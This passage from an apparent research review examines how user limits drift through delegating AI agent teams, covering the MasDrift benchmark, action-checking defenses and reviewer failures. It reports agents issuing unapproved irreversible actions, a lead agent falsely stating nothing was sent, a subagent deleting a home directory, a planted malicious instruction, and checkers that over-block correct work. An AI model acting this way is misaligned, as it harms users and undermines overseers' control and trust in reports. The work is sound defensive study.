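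The effect depended on the task and on how the instructions were worded. When agents sorted patients in a simulated emergency room, most models recovered after taking over, and only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift in the test without a goal switch. GPT-5-mini returned fully to its goal only when its instructions said explicitly that the whole budget, including stocks already held, had to serve that goal. Some of the apparent drift therefore came from misreading the instructions, which clearer wording can reduce. Menon and colleagues ran only five or ten simulations per test, and all their models date from 2025 or earlier.

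In this report's terms, κ depended on what the agent inherited. The same instructions that kept an agent on course from a clean start often failed to bring it back after it inherited another agent's drift, as in a basin of attraction. This also complicates the case for references, because a full history preserves every mistake made since the user's request as well as the request itself. A worker that receives the original request and a fresh brief has less earlier drift to imitate than one that receives the whole transcript.

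Other agents can also weaken an instruction during a discussion. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, gave ten copies of a model fixed personas, five strongly in favor of subsidies for electric cars and five strongly against. After each of 20 rounds, the agents answered a six-item survey that placed them on a scale from −1 to 1. When they answered alone, every agent of all five models stayed on its assigned side. In discussion, the share that ended on its own side was:

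| Model | Share on assigned side after discussion | Average shift alone | Average shift in discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 0.26 | 0.51 |

The newer and more capable models were not steadier. Testing each agent alone would have missed most of the difference, although Claude Opus 5 already moved noticeably by itself. The agents working alone also wrote no statements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hearing others. A persona that changes its mind after a good argument may be behaving sensibly, but a worker shouldn't give up a ban on payments however persuasive the team lead is. The study shows that an instruction can stay in the prompt and lose influence, but not how often this would happen to an explicit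 limit.

### Reserved actions in trees of agents

The vendor-payment task comes from MasDrift, a benchmark by Xu and colleagues with 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. Each task requires an average of 4.3 preparatory steps and reserves about three actions, nearly all of them irreversible, for the user's approval. The agents have tools for both, so a worker that drafts a referral letter can also fax it. The tasks involve no attacks on the system or attempts to trick the agents.

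Xu and colleagues ran the tasks in nine structures. One was a single agent. In four others, two, four or eight equal peers passed work among themselves, with two versions of the four-peer group. The other four were trees in which supervisors delegated to workers, with one, two or three levels of delegation and again two versions of the middle size. There were five models and a mixed team in which GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, led workers running on the much weaker GPT-5.4 Nano. With two defenses tested in every structure except the single agent, the design comes to 90,000 runs. (The published token totals imply somewhat fewer, because they fit 200 tasks per structure for GPT-5.6 Sol, not 600.)

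Averaged over the five models, single agents carried out a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, peers in 0.7% and trees in 11.7%. Trees also completed more tasks, 97% compared with about 86%. In trees, the rate of unauthorized actions rose from 2.7% with one level to 19.8% with three.

One case shows the mechanism the benchmark was designed to find. A user asked a mixed team to prepare a child's immunization record for a school, with a nurse to review it before anything was sent. The lead passed this condition to both supervisors. The first supervisor forwarded empty messages to its two workers, who inferred the task but not the condition, and both sent the record to the school. The second supervisor's side received the condition, and the agents there stopped at a draft and asked the user. In its final report, the lead wrongly stated that nothing had been sent.

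This fits the idea that agents with the user's words in view respect limits better than agents with a paraphrase. But the instructions also differed between structures. Xu and colleagues told the single agent to stay within what the user had asked for. They told tree workers to stay within the brief, finish it completely and use all relevant tools, and they told supervisors to call any tool that still seemed useful before finishing. They gave peers no such encouragement to use tools. Some of the difference between 0.7% and 11.7% may come from these instructions rather than from restatement.

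### Most losses came at the first handoff

A judge model also checked the messages between agents to see whether the user's limit had survived. If it had not, the judge recorded the first handoff where the limit was weakened or dropped. The lead agent receives the user's own words, so the first handoff between agents is the one from the lead. That handoff accounted for 88%, 84% and 72% of losses in trees with one, two and three levels, respectively.

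If each of three successive handoffs had the same small chance of losing the limit, each would account for about a third of the losses. In a three-level tree, nearly three-quarters came at the first handoff, so equal noise at every layer would not produce this pattern. The mismatch is probably even larger, because the handoffs seem to be numbered in the order they happened, not by level. In a one-level tree, every worker is a single handoff from the lead, yet 12% of losses came at the second handoff. If the numbering does follow that order, the first handoff in a three-level tree is one of 14 downward handoffs, not one of three.

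The evidence that losses concentrate at the first handoff has some weaknesses. Teams led by GPT-5.6 Sol account for three-quarters of recorded losses. When DeepSeek V4 Flash led, only 53% of losses came at the first handoff and 45% came at the second. The table of first losses also disagrees with the loss rates for two models. It lists 733 losses for Qwen3.7 Plus, but the rates imply about 55, and it lists 110 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but the rates imply about 326. The concentration is still large enough that the assumption of equal noise at every handoff looks wrong, at least for some lead models.

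A better model gives the first handoff its own loss rate, ε_1. The share of briefs that still have the limit after k handoffs is then

(1−ε_1)(1−ε)^(k−1).

With ε_1 = 10% and ε = 1%, the loss is 12% after three handoffs and 18% after ten. A researcher who measured the 12% and assumed a constant loss rate per handoff would predict 34% after ten. Extrapolating from short chains can therefore overestimate the loss in longer ones.

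The same applies to numerical errors. Suppose the first handoff adds an error with a standard deviation of $30 and each later one adds an error with a standard deviation of $10. With κ = 0.2, the standard deviation of the total error falls from $30 after the first handoff to $23 after the third and $17 after the tenth. Its long-run value is the same as if every handoff had a standard deviation of $10, but in a chain of three handoffs, the first error still accounts for over two-thirds of the variance. A designer of short chains would gain most by protecting the first restatement from error, or by sending the user's words directly to the workers.

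A dedicated heading in the brief does not reliably preserve the user's authorization boundary. Supervisors in MasDrift had to write every brief under fixed headings, including one for this boundary, but teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol still lost it in 45% of runs.

### Depth also meant more opportunities to act

Xu and colleagues point out that deeper trees also had more agents, handoffs and tool use, so they don't attribute the rise in unauthorized actions to depth alone. For a rough comparison, the table averages their results for the five models without defenses.

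| Levels | Tasks with an unauthorized action | Runs in which the limit was lost | Tool calls per run | Reserved actions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 15% | 15 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 11.7% | 10% | 33 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 19.8% | 13% | 69 | 11.1 |

From one level to two, the number of reserved actions per tool call doubled, so more tool use can't explain the whole increase. From two levels to three, that rate barely changed while the number of tool calls doubled, so the second increase seems to come from more opportunities to make the same mistake. The loss of limits did not grow with depth.

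Xu and colleagues conclude that deeper trees put more agents with tools below the point where the limit was lost, rather than losing it more often. This explains only a small part of the results for some models. In three-level trees, Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out reserved actions in 23% of tasks but lost the limit in only 1% of runs. So in at least 22% of tasks, agents took a reserved action even though the judge had found the limit intact in the briefs. GPT-5.4 Nano shows the same pattern, with reserved actions in 15% of tasks and the limit lost in 3% of runs. When the researchers tested the judge against human labels, it missed about one loss in six, which is far too few to account for the gap.

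GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern. It lost the limit in about half of its tree runs but took reserved actions in only 1% of tasks, presumably because its workers avoid such actions by default. When GPT-5.4 Nano replaced those workers, the limit was lost about as often, but the rate of reserved actions rose to 25%, well above the 9% for trees made up entirely of GPT-5.4 Nano. Leaving the limit out of a brief therefore matters most when the worker doesn't avoid reserved actions by default.

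### Checking actions against a record outside the chain

The first of the two defenses, called Source, relies on the user's request rather than the briefs. Before work starts, a separate agent reads the request and the list of tools, and writes one rule for each tool. Each rule stays outside the chain and gives a scope, such as this week's pending vendor payments, and a stage, which records whether the user has authorized the action now, reserved it for later approval or ruled it out.

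Whenever an agent tries to use a tool, the program compares the details of the call with the rule. It assigns a scope level ρ of 0 if the call fits the scope, 1 if this is unclear and 2 if it does not fit. The stage level ζ is 0 for actions authorized now, 1 for those that need approval and 2 for those ruled out. The verdict is the stricter of the two,

max(ρ, ζ),

where 0 allows the call, 1 asks the user and 2 blocks it. In the vendor-payment task, drafting the batch is at stage 0 and issuing a payment is at stage 1. A worker that has never heard of the ban will still trigger a request for approval if it tries to pay.

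The second defense, Chain, starts from the same rules but passes them down from agent to agent. At each handoff, a model uses the subtask and the inherited rules to propose tighter rules for the next agent, and ordinary code discards any change that would loosen a rule. The model isn't given the user's request.

| Configuration | Unauthorized actions: none / Source / Chain | Change in completion: Source / Chain | Required calls blocked: Source / Chain |
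|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% / 5.1% / 0% | +0.7 / −6.5 | 2.9% / 16.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% / 3.1% / 0% | −1.9 / −29.3 | 1.4% / 54.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% / 2.0% / 0% | +1.1 / −5.0 | 0.7% / 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% / 5.2% / 0.2% | −4.1 / −11.4 | 1.6% / 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% / 0.4% / 0% | −1.2 / −8.0 | 0.4% / 7.7% |
| Sol leading Nano | 12.5% / 2.0% / 0% | −4.5 / −36.3 | 3.5% / 51.7% |

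Chain practically eliminated unauthorized actions, but it did so by blocking much of the work the user had asked for. Handoffs can only tighten its rules, so later ones can't undo a mistaken restriction, and the share of needed permissions that survive shrinks with each handoff, as the ban's chance of survival did. If each handoff wrongly restricts 10% of the still allowed tools that agents further down will need, 27% are restricted after three handoffs and 65% after ten. Chain's error still grows with depth, but the agents now do too little instead of too much.

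Source lowered completion by at most 4.5 points, and the count of its remaining unauthorized actions overstates the problem. The experiment had no live user, so the software automatically approved every request for confirmation, and most of the remaining actions had received this approval. When Xu and colleagues recalculated the results as if the user had refused every request, at most 0.1% of tasks had an unauthorized action. Completion fell by a further 5.8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and by at most 1.1 for the others. A real user would approve some requests and refuse others. Agents could also change their plans after a refusal, which the recalculation did not allow.

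For a yes-or-no limit, Source comes close to κ = 1 at the moment of action. It stopped or questioned 98% to 100% of attempts at reserved actions. It also failed to allow 1% to 5% of required calls, which is a reading error. One agent writes the rules once for the whole tree, so every layer shares any mistake in a rule, but this misreading doesn't grow as layers are added.

The effect of Source on the briefs is less clear. With Source in place, teams led by GPT-5.6 Sol lost the limit in about 1% of runs, down from 45% or more. Xu and colleagues write that nothing about the handoffs had changed. But the judge based its verdicts on the handoff messages, and the defended agents' instructions had an added section about the rules, which probably put the limit back into the briefs. In that case, Source both made the limit less likely to be lost and stopped actions. MasDrift has no condition in which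 workers can read the user's request but nothing checks their actions, so it can't show how much access alone would achieve.

### Signed records and changed requests

An outside record has to stay current and resist tampering. Li and colleagues, in their paper on constraint drift, propose storing each rule as a signed token. Each token contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the rule's wording, a test that software can run, the rule's scope, an expiry date and a version number. Before any critical action, the system checks that the agent is using the latest version, has authority for that action and passes the test for every active rule. It then records the decision in a log that nobody can alter without being detected.

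Source fixes its rules at the start, so its record goes out of date if the user later withdraws a permission. The signed scheme's version number addresses this problem, because an agent that cites an old version cannot act, even if its brief never mentioned the change.

Li and colleagues prove that every critical action has passed these checks, provided that the system routes all such actions through them and each test correctly captures its rule. The second condition is harder to meet. A signature can show that nobody has changed a rule since it was written, but not that the rule matches what the user meant, so the reading error remains. Li and colleagues describe their design as a blueprint, and its strongest form needs software that can predict what a command will do.

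### A deletion that the original request would not have prevented

In July 2026, several people reported that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had deleted their files while running GPT-5.6. In the best-known case, *Incident 1671* in the AI Incident Database, the investor Matt Shumer reported that during a cleanup task, a subagent assigned to review work had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory. Xu and colleagues open their paper with this case as an example of a limit that was lost when work was delegated.

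OpenAI gave a different explanation. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said the deletions most commonly occurred when users had given Codex full access to the computer, without a sandbox (a restricted area that limits what a program can touch) or automatic review of its actions (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to redefine HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, to point to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

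On this account, the subagent was trying to remove a temporary folder, a reasonable part of the cleanup. Its delegation error may have been zero, in which case rereading the user's request would not have helped. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) lists the remedies OpenAI announced, which were mostly external: a change to the model's instructions, a push toward safer permission settings and extra safeguards in the surrounding software.

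Under a rule that lets the agent delete temporary files, even an outside check would have allowed this command if it had tested only the type of action or relied on the agent's description of the folder. To block the command, the check would have had to determine which folder the variable pointed to when the command ran.

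## Does checking work upward supply the correction?

Suppose the worker in the payment example writes back before starting, "I will check the payments, build the batch and release it." The team lead could object, but the lead's own brief treats release as a normal stage of the job, so the plan looks right and the lead approves it. An upward check can remove inherited error only if the checker compares the plan with something closer to the user's request than the brief that introduced the error.

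### What each check compares

| Check | Standard of comparison | Errors it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| The worker restates its task before starting | what its parent meant | the latest slip |
| A supervisor reviews the result | the supervisor's own objective, unless it also has the source | the latest slip, and inherited error only with the source |
| The worker asks the user | the source | any error the question brings up |
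| A manager two levels up checks the worker | that manager's objective | slips from the last two handoffs |

Review by the direct supervisor is a common default. In *AutoSwarm* (2026), a framework for groups of agents, the agent that delegates a task also writes the criteria for the result, and the direct supervisor normally reviews it. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes a system with two checks. A local verifier compares each subagent's report with its brief, and a global verifier compares the final answer with the constraints of the whole task. The global check can catch inherited error, but only at the end, which is too late if a subagent has already issued a payment.

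A worker who asks the user gets the objective directly from its source, including any change of mind. The wording of the question matters. A user who is thinking about the figures may say yes to "Is the batch in order?", while "May I issue these 14 payments now?" brings up the limit. The worker also needs a reason to ask, and a brief that doesn't mention approval doesn't give one.

A check that skips a level is harder to classify. Suppose each layer receives its brief and then moves a fraction κ of the way toward the objective two levels up:

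e_{k+1} = (1−κ)(e_k + ε_k) + κe_{k−1}.

The weights on the two old errors add up to 1, so an error that both higher layers share passes through in full. Moving κe_k to the left side gives

e_{k+1} + κe_k = e_k + κe_{k−1} + (1−κ)ε_k.

The sum e_k + κe_{k−1} is therefore a random walk, and in a long chain the error spreads at (1−κ)/(1+κ) times the uncorrected rate. With κ = 0.5 and slips of $10, the spread after 100 layers is about $34 instead of $100, and it keeps growing. Skipping a level works much better in a short chain, because the user is two levels above the second layer. At the third layer the spread is about $9, compared with $17 without the check.

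### From catching errors to correction strength

Now consider a check that does use the source. It catches an inherited error with probability q and, when it does, removes a fraction r of it. The average error left is

(1−q)e + q(1−r)e = (1−qr)e,

so the average correction strength is κ = qr. A check that catches a quarter of errors and removes 80% of each has a κ of 0.2.

The same average error can lead to different results for the user. Suppose a flagging threshold is set at $140, which is $40 too high. If every worker removes a fifth of the error, they all use $132 and flag an invoice that is off by $135. If the correction instead comes from a check with q = 0.25 and r = 0.8, a quarter of the workers use $108 and the rest still use $140. The average is again $132, but three-quarters of the workers miss the invoice. The average is even less informative when the error is a missing ban on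 payments, because a worker who never learns of the ban gets no benefit from another worker's correction.

Missed cases also widen the long-run spread. If catches are independent, the stationary variance is σ²/(qr(2−r)). The table uses slips of $10, no bias and an average κ of 0.2 throughout.

| Chance of catching, q | Share removed, r | Long-run spread | Errors that three checks in a row miss |
|---|---|---|---|
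| 1 | 0.2 | $17 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | $18 | 13% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | $20 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 1 | $22 | 51% |

These figures assume that every error has the same chance of discovery. Suppose instead that each check catches half of one kind of error and none of another, equally common kind. The average q is still 0.25, but after ten checks half of all errors remain, compared with 6% if every error had a 25% chance of being caught at each check. Since κ is zero for the errors that checkers never notice, those errors build up as a random walk. If they account for half the variance of each slip, they alone produce a spread of $71 after 100 layers.

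There is some evidence that reviewers miss the same errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had language models review 30 Korean-language programs, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Single reviews found 20% to 40% of the errors on average, depending on the reviewer. In one comparison, the model that had written the material found 37% of the errors, and adding a second review by the same model raised the total only to 43%. If the two reviews had missed errors independently, the total would have been at least 49%. Adding a review by a different model, GPT-5.4, raised the total to 57%, still below the 64% expected if the misses were independent.

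The other model in the mixed pair was also a strong reviewer, and the pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone. A matching program determined which errors each reviewer had found, and nobody checked its results by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But multiplying the miss rates of several reviewers as if they missed errors independently still looks too optimistic.

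### False alarms

A checker can also reject correct work, and if errors are rare, most of its rejections may be mistaken. Suppose 5% of briefs are wrong, and a check catches 80% of those but also rejects 10% of correct briefs. It then rejects 135 of every 1,000 briefs, and 95 of those are correct. If each mistaken rejection does harm C and each caught error prevents harm L, the check is worthwhile only when L is more than about 2.4 times C. Catching an unauthorized payment easily meets that condition, but catching a slightly loose flagging threshold may not.

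Repeated checks multiply the problem. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, correct work passes three checks in a row 73% of the time and ten checks 35% of the time. A mistaken repair may also introduce an error of its own. If f is the rate of such repairs per layer and s the typical size of the new error, the stationary variance becomes

(σ² + f·s²)/(qr(2−r)).

The long-run variance nearly doubles when f = 0.1, s = $30 and σ = $10. The error stays bounded, but more checking no longer guarantees a smaller error.

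Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe verifiers that keep rejecting answers that already satisfy the task, causing needless rounds of revision. They added a steering agent to a team of five agents that answered questions by searching for information. The steering agent saw the original goal and the messages between agents, and could add guidance to a message or send it back.

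When an untrained model steered at every handoff, the team's average score fell by 7.14 points, from about 42, and agent turns per task rose from 9.2 to 24.1. The model had access to the source throughout, but that wasn't enough to make its corrections good. After reinforcement learning, in which the model tried interventions and learned from their effect on the final answer, steering at every handoff raised the score by 5.34 points, with 11.9 turns per task.

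Even the trained version lowered the scores on two sets of simpler questions by about 3 points each, though it raised the score on one set of multi-step questions from 38.8 to 56.9. The training also relied on questions with known answers. A company that wants to train a checker for its payment limits would first need a reliable way to tell whether an intervention had helped.

Stricter reviewing has a similar drawback in *OS-Themis* (2026), a system that judges whether agents have completed tasks on a computer screen. Adding a critical reviewer raised precision, the share of approved runs that deserved approval, from 85.7% to 92.8%. It also lowered recall, the share of good runs that were approved, from 88.4% to 82.3%. That trade-off is worthwhile before an irreversible action, but reviewing this strictly at every handoff of a long chain would stop a lot of good work.

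### Agent systems with and without central review

The figures most often used to argue for central review come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025). They compared a single agent with several kinds of teams on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software repair. In independent teams, a program simply joined the agents' outputs. In centralized teams, an orchestrator divided the work, checked the results and combined them. In decentralized teams, agents debated one another. They report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times.

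Both numbers measure how much extra work coordination failures caused, not the ratio of failed tasks. Kim and colleagues estimated them from the text the agents produced while working. They put the amplification of task failures at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The table also gives the ratio calculated from their average success rates.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Failures relative to one agent | Reported amplification of extra work | Omitted context |
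|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 15.8–25.2% |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 24.1% |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 8.3% |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 11.2% |

Teams with a central reviewer had fewer failures than agents working in parallel unchecked, but no fewer than single agents. Teams of peers without a central reviewer did about as well as teams with one. The amplification factor did not significantly predict success by itself once the statistical model included other team properties, such as efficiency.

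*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) sets the two amplification figures, 17.2 and 4.4, beside a model in which a central hub detects each worker's error with probability d, leaving a share 1−d of the errors. The figures can't be used to estimate d, because in this model a team of n agents can multiply the failure rate by at most n, and the main experiments used no more than four agents. A factor of 17.2 is too large to be the increase in failure rate that the model describes, so the ratio between the two figures doesn't support a d of about 74%.

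The omitted-context column comes closest to measuring delegation error. It counts failures to use facts, relationships or conditions that agents had already established. An orchestrator that remembers a condition can notice when a worker's result ignores it. But the orchestrator in these teams also planned the work, and there was only one level of delegation below it, so the experiments don't show how well an orchestrator reviews work when its own brief is already wrong.

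Results also varied by task. Centralized teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could research different sources in parallel, but 50.3% lower on planning in a Minecraft environment, where each step depended on the last.

Removing a reviewer from an otherwise unchanged system gives cleaner evidence. *An Evidence-Grounded Multi-Agent System for High-Level Bio-Robot Design* (2026) did this for a team of agents that designs biological robots from a library of parts. Without the review agents, scores fell on 38 of 50 requests, and false reports that the library lacked something rose from 3 to 10. The gain came from comparing claims with retrieved records, so the result supports review as a source of correction, but not specifically review against a user's limits.

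### What the reviewer can see

*Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (Joshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores the user's objective separately from the plan. Agents may revise the plan, but the reviewer judges the results against the objective. On 53 clinical questions, one version scored an average of 19.89 points higher than the same model answering directly, but the median change was a drop of 1.46 points. Five questions accounted for almost two-thirds of the average gain. The cost per question rose from $0.29 to $2.13.

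That comparison adds planning, separate workers and review together, so it doesn't isolate the reviewer's contribution. In individual runs, the reviewer found real errors and directed repairs in some terminal tasks, but in one task with a virtual machine the additional checks disrupted a working environment.

Song varied whether reviewers saw the original request. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3 with the request and 32.1 without it, while two weaker models scored 2 to 3 points higher without it. Song did not test these differences for significance, and some of them depend on how one counts failed reviews. More importantly, the planted errors were defects in the material itself, such as factual mistakes and contradictions, and a careful reader could find many of them without knowing the request. A payment batch can be free of such defects even though sending it would break the user's limit. The study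 therefore provides little evidence about whether the request helps a reviewer notice a changed objective.

Reviewers also need to see the work. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) gave verifiers records of what agents had done, then hid a subagent's work, leaving only its assignment and result. The verifiers then gave a wrong verdict or none in 30.9% of the cases they had judged correctly with the full record. Restoring the hidden work corrected 86.9% of these failures.

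Some of that loss is inconsistency in the verifier. In a smaller test, asking the same verifier again without new evidence recovered 23% to 33% of the lost judgments. Listing only the actions and tools recovered 34% to 54%, and providing the exact record recovered 74% to 83%. Most of the recovery therefore depended on evidence, which a supervisor lacks if it reads only the worker's final message. If the worker reports "batch complete", for example, the supervisor cannot tell whether the worker also sent the money.

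It also matters whether a verifier fails by giving a wrong verdict or by giving no verdict. When the researchers hid details behind a single summarized action, verifiers that judged directly gave a wrong verdict in 15.8% of cases and no verdict in 0.7%. Verifiers that first had to identify their evidence gave a wrong verdict in 10.6% and no verdict in 24.0%. Before a payment, "cannot tell" is a useful answer if it leads to a question to the user, but it only stops the work if there is no one to ask.

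### Walking back to the last aligned step

After a check finds an error, someone has to decide how much of the work to undo. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to do this for single agents. The model starts at the step where an outside detector finds that the agent seems to have left its task, then moves backward, comparing each step with the original task. It stops after finding several aligned steps in a row, because a single aligned step can occur in the middle of a bad stretch.

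For each drifted step, the model also lists the changes the agent made to the outside world. If the agent only read information, the system restores the conversation to a point before the drift and lets the agent continue. If the agent changed anything, the system sends the case to a human, because erasing a message from the agent's history doesn't undo an email or payment that has already been sent.

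The researchers planted a malicious instruction in the history of an agent working on 40 simulated office and household tasks. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, reached 35.3% of its goals without the instruction and 0% with the instruction and no recovery. A small model trained for recovery raised the figure to 27.5%, and GPT-4o in the same role raised it to 32.5%. An untrained version of the small model left it at 0%.

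In a second experiment, the harmful instruction stayed in the environment, for example in a mailbox the agent would read again, so the system also had to add a warning to the restored conversation. With the trained recovery model, the GPT-4o agent recovered about as well as before, reaching 35.0% of its goals compared with 42.5% without the planted instruction. The weaker GPT-4o-mini agent reached only 7.5%, compared with 20%, because it often failed to use the warning.

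The first experiment mostly measures r. The trained model restored 78% of the attainable performance after a detector had pointed to the problem. If the detector found only half of such problems, the average benefit would fall to about 39%. Detection may be the harder part in delegation, because a planted instruction for an unrelated task is far easier to spot than a condition missing from a brief.

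In a delegation chain, the equivalent would be to go back up through the briefs to the last one that still contained the user's limit, and delegate again from there. That requires permission to rewrite the briefs below that point, because a supervisor who sees an error but can't change the assignment has an r of zero. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) found that success fell by 10.2 percentage points when an orchestrator could no longer revise the subtasks it had delegated. The test used tasks whose requirements could change, so the drop reflects the value of adapting as well as of repairing mistakes.

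### What human organizations add

Williamson gave the loss of control in a hierarchy an explicit formula. A firm has n levels, each manager supervises s people, and only the s^(n−1) workers at the bottom produce anything. If each level carries out a fraction α of what the level above intended, useful output is

Q = θ(αs)^(n−1),

where θ is a constant. With α = 0.9 and s = 5, another level multiplies the number of workers by 5 but output by only 4.5. Suppose a fully controlled worker produces 2.5 times a worker's wage and each level earns 1.5 times as much as the one below. The most profitable firm then has six levels. At α = 0.95 it has eleven. Halving the loss at each level makes a taller hierarchy worthwhile, but a limit remains, just as checks against the brief slow the drift in a chain of agents without stopping it.

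Calvo and Wellisz later showed that the limit depends on how supervision works. Loss of control puts no limit on the number of levels if employees can't tell when a supervisor is watching, but it may if they can. This argument concerns effort, because an employee who might be observed at any time has a reason to work properly all the time. That incentive doesn't help an agent that tries hard to follow the wrong brief. For misunderstandings, regular checks remain safer than random ones.

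In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), the economist Anthony Downs describes several ways officials protect themselves from distorted information. They seek the same information from more than one source, including people outside the organization. They discount reports from subordinates whose biases they know. They bypass middle managers or keep the hierarchy flat, and they use messages with fixed definitions that leave little room for interpretation.

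Each method has a counterpart in the model. An outside source supplies an independent reading, and a flatter hierarchy has fewer handoffs. Fixed definitions lower σ. Discounting a known slant subtracts the bias b, but this works only while the slant stays the same. An official who discounts a subordinate's optimism after the subordinate has become more cautious adds a new error. Downs explains how such corrections could work but doesn't measure them.

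US Army doctrine combines several of them. A commander's intent states the purpose of an operation and the result it should achieve, and leaders two levels down should understand it. Orders therefore include the intent of the headquarters one and two levels up. Right after receiving an order, subordinates give a confirmation brief, in which they say how they understand the intent and their own tasks. Once they have a plan, they explain it to the commander in a backbrief.

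The confirmation brief mainly catches misunderstandings introduced between two levels. Knowing the intent two levels up lets a subordinate notice some errors by the commander in between, although errors from higher up can still get through. The backbrief may be the more useful check for AI agents. A language model can repeat "prepare the batch for approval and release" word for word without revealing what it will do, but if its plan lists "issue 14 payments", anyone who knows the limit can see the problem.

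I-PASS is a program that structures how hospital doctors hand over patients at a change of shift. The name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who restates the main points. Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals. After the program was introduced, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions (23%), and preventable harm to patients fell by 30%. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before.

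The study compared the hospitals before and after the change, without a simultaneous control group, and the program also included training, observation and a campaign to keep the practice going. So the 23% isn't the effect of restating alone or a value of κ. As a rough illustration, cutting the earlier 3% loss per handoff by 23% would lower the loss after ten handoffs from 26% to 21%, but the loss would still grow with each handoff.

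The design of the checks carries over to AI agents more than the size of their benefits does. Agents can pass down the exact intent of every level with almost no effort, which a busy officer or doctor can't. But the incoming doctor can examine the patient and read the chart, while a subagent may have only its brief. Doctors and officers also share years of training and can ask a colleague when something seems odd. Copies of one model share even more of their background, including its gaps, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

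### When reviewers share the mistake

The obvious objection to upward checking is that the reviewer may be no better informed or more capable than the agents it reviews. If every copy of a model reads "prepare for release" as permission to pay, reviewers running that model will approve the payment too. If the work is too specialized for the supervisor to judge, the supervisor may accept a confident report whether or not it is right. In the delegation study by Stojanovska and colleagues, for example, GPT-5 accepted an answer about the wrong work.

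Starting a fresh session for the review doesn't clearly solve this. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposed it to free a model from the reasoning that had produced its work. In Song's later reanalysis, which excluded unreliable records, reviews scored 28.6 in a fresh session and 27.1 in the original session, but the difference was not significant. Reviews from the two settings also overlapped in the errors they found about as much as repeated reviews in the same setting did. Using a different model was associated with less overlap.

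Defenders of review reply that a checker need not rely on its own opinion, because tests, records and users can supply evidence from outside the chain. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that reviews scientific papers. When the system ran the papers' code, the rate at which it wrongly judged claims to be supported fell from 8.0% to 6.5%. That is a modest gain on 28 papers, but a program's output doesn't depend on how persuasive the paper is.

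Someone still has to choose the test. If the team lead writes it from a brief that has lost the payment ban, a worker can pass by issuing the banned payments. The test then enforces the inherited error more reliably than a vague instruction would. A test helps with delegation error only if its author works from the user's request.

Checking records has a similar strength but a different limitation. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) describes a system that doesn't accept a model's report that it has finished. Instead, a separate program checks a log for the required events. The log can show that a payment went out even if every agent believes otherwise, but not whether the user wanted it to. To check that, the program needs a rule from the request, as in the check of each action that Xu and colleagues tested.

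Of these sources, only the user knows what the request meant, but the user has limited time and often sees only what the chain reports. In the immunization case from MasDrift, the lead agent falsely reported that nothing had gone out, so a user who reviewed the report would have found nothing to correct. If an agent had shown the user the actual document and recipient and asked before sending, the user would have had the evidence and a chance to say no.
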